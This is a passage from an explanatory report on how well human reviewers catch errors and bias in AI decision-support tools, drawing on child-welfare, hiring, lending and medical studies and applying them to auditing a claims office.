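This weakens the argument that hiding the AI's summary from reviewers in the claims office until they enter a provisional outcome would improve their decisions. Hiding it could still help the auditor. If a reviewer enters the right start date, then changes it after seeing the AI's wrong one, the log will show that the reviewer originally had the right date.

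Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those judgements were no less accurate than before. An office that asks its reviewers whether the AI still works well should therefore not rely heavily on a yes.

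Specialists can also make little use of a good AI's answers. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists assessed 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged every severe case, along with some moderate ones. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases without the AI and improved only slightly with it.

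### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

An AI can also have a bias that no single case reveals, such as favouring men. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct this kind of bias. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, which they presented in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

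Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

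Participants picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it gave the two applicants very different grades. A log showing overrides in about 45% of cases would look like vigorous oversight, even though participants followed the fair AI no more often than the biased one.

Participants often overrode the AI, but the biased advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

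In its summary, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, although it had no group in which the generic AI decided alone. Without overseers, the AI would probably have favoured men more consistently, so the overseers may have removed some of its bias.

A more direct comparison of earnings showed that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and that those who had an AI earned no more than those without one. The AI had learned from the same pool of applicants, which may have made it look better than it was.

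In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a research synthesis, supports this complaint. It cites evidence that people who learn the correct answer after each case get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's.

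### A fault that tested child-welfare staff

Few organisations will run a randomised trial on their own reviewers, but software faults sometimes create something close to one. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each call. Staff used it to help decide whether to investigate. For the riskiest cases, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

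The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Staff did not simply follow the screen, because they investigated cases with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that should not have had it.

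Most of these overrides seem to have been sound. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Comparing families with the same correct score also shows how far a wrong display moved the decision. Staff investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate even when the displayed score was far too low.

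The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff discounted these only in the top band, and they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those families may have needed investigation for reasons the score did not cover.

### Using the office's own faults

The claims office can use the same method. Suppose that for a week after an update, the AI misreads start dates on policies scanned at one branch and wrongly recommends refusing 400 claims. In April the office finds the fault and reruns the corrected AI on every claim from that week. It finds in the log that reviewers overrode 120 of the 400 wrong refusals, a catch rate of 30% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 35%), but only 1% of the correct refusals. The errors were real, and no test affected the reviewers' behavior.

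For this to work, the auditor must be able to identify every faulty output afterwards, including those nobody noticed. If the office counts only the errors that reviewers reported, the calculated catch rate will be 100%. The log also has to store what the screen displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the displayed scores but could not have reconstructed them later, because the fault was not reproducible.

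The faulty cases must also be comparable with the others, apart from the fault. If the branch handles unusually complicated policies, reviewers may read its claims more closely every week. The auditor can check this by looking at how often reviewers overrode its refusals before the update. In Allegheny County, some scores also changed because a case had developed, for example when someone new was named as the suspected abuser. Staff may have heard that name in the call, and would then appear to have spotted a fault when they only had newer information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

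Reviewers also talk to each other. If one of them notices the wrong dates on Wednesday and emails the other 39, the 400 claims no longer provide 400 independent measurements of attention. An override rate that jumps from 5% to 80% overnight is a good sign for the office, but the average of the two rates is a poor guide to how well reviewers will catch the next fault. As with planted errors, the catch rate for wrong dates may not apply to missed exclusions.

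### Why some reviewers caught more than others

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. The studies differ most on knowledge:

| Study | What reviewers had besides the AI's output | Power to overrule it | Result |
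|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | The recording, with unlimited replays | Full | Better than a failing AI, worse than physicians alone |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | The same applicant details that the AI used | Full | Biased advice shifted choices |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The case and a hearing | Full | Less unnecessary bail than the score alone, but no gain from seeing it |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The phone call and the county's records | Supervisor's approval needed for some cases | Staff overrode wrong scores more often |

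The child-welfare staff had the least authority of the four groups but produced the best evidence of catching errors. Authority therefore does not explain the differences between the groups, although reviewers need it to correct anything. Time does not explain the heart-sound result either, because participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

The child-welfare staff did have evidence that the fault had not affected. They heard the call, and when the model received a zero for a family's history, they could still look up the real history. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the time staff had to inspect those records and their experience screening calls before the score existed, and ask whether staff hired later would do as well. In the claims office, reviewers can check the policy itself as the staff checked the county's records, provided they open it and remember how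 to read it.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but experienced reviewers still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced rated 46% correctly. When it was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly.

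The task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly looked at diagnosis, where there is a right answer, while people tend to ignore algorithms when forecasting behaviour. The physicians and the recruiters fit that pattern. Checking a claim is closer to diagnosis, so an auditor should worry more about reviewers who accept too much, though a start date is much easier to verify than a heart murmur. These explanations are plausible but untested, because there are only four studies and they differ in so many ways.

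### From the laboratory to daily work

Catch rates measured in a laboratory could be higher or lower than those in an ordinary office. The AI was wrong on half of the heart recordings and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Errors in daily work are usually much rarer, and people miss rare errors more often. Schlicker and colleagues add that fatigue and competing demands would make the job harder in a clinic. But their participants could not examine a patient or see other clinical information, either of which might have exposed the AI's mistakes. Wrong answers also could not harm a patient, and people may take more care when they could.

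Laboratory experiments are more useful for finding out whether a safeguard can fail. One careful trial found no benefit from having reviewers judge a claim before seeing the AI's summary, so an office that relies on this safeguard should test it on its own claims. It could hide the summary at first for a random half of the planted errors and show it from the start for the other half. If reviewers catch 30% of errors with the summary visible from the start and 50% with it hidden at first, the office needs a little over 90 planted errors in each half, or about five per reviewer, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
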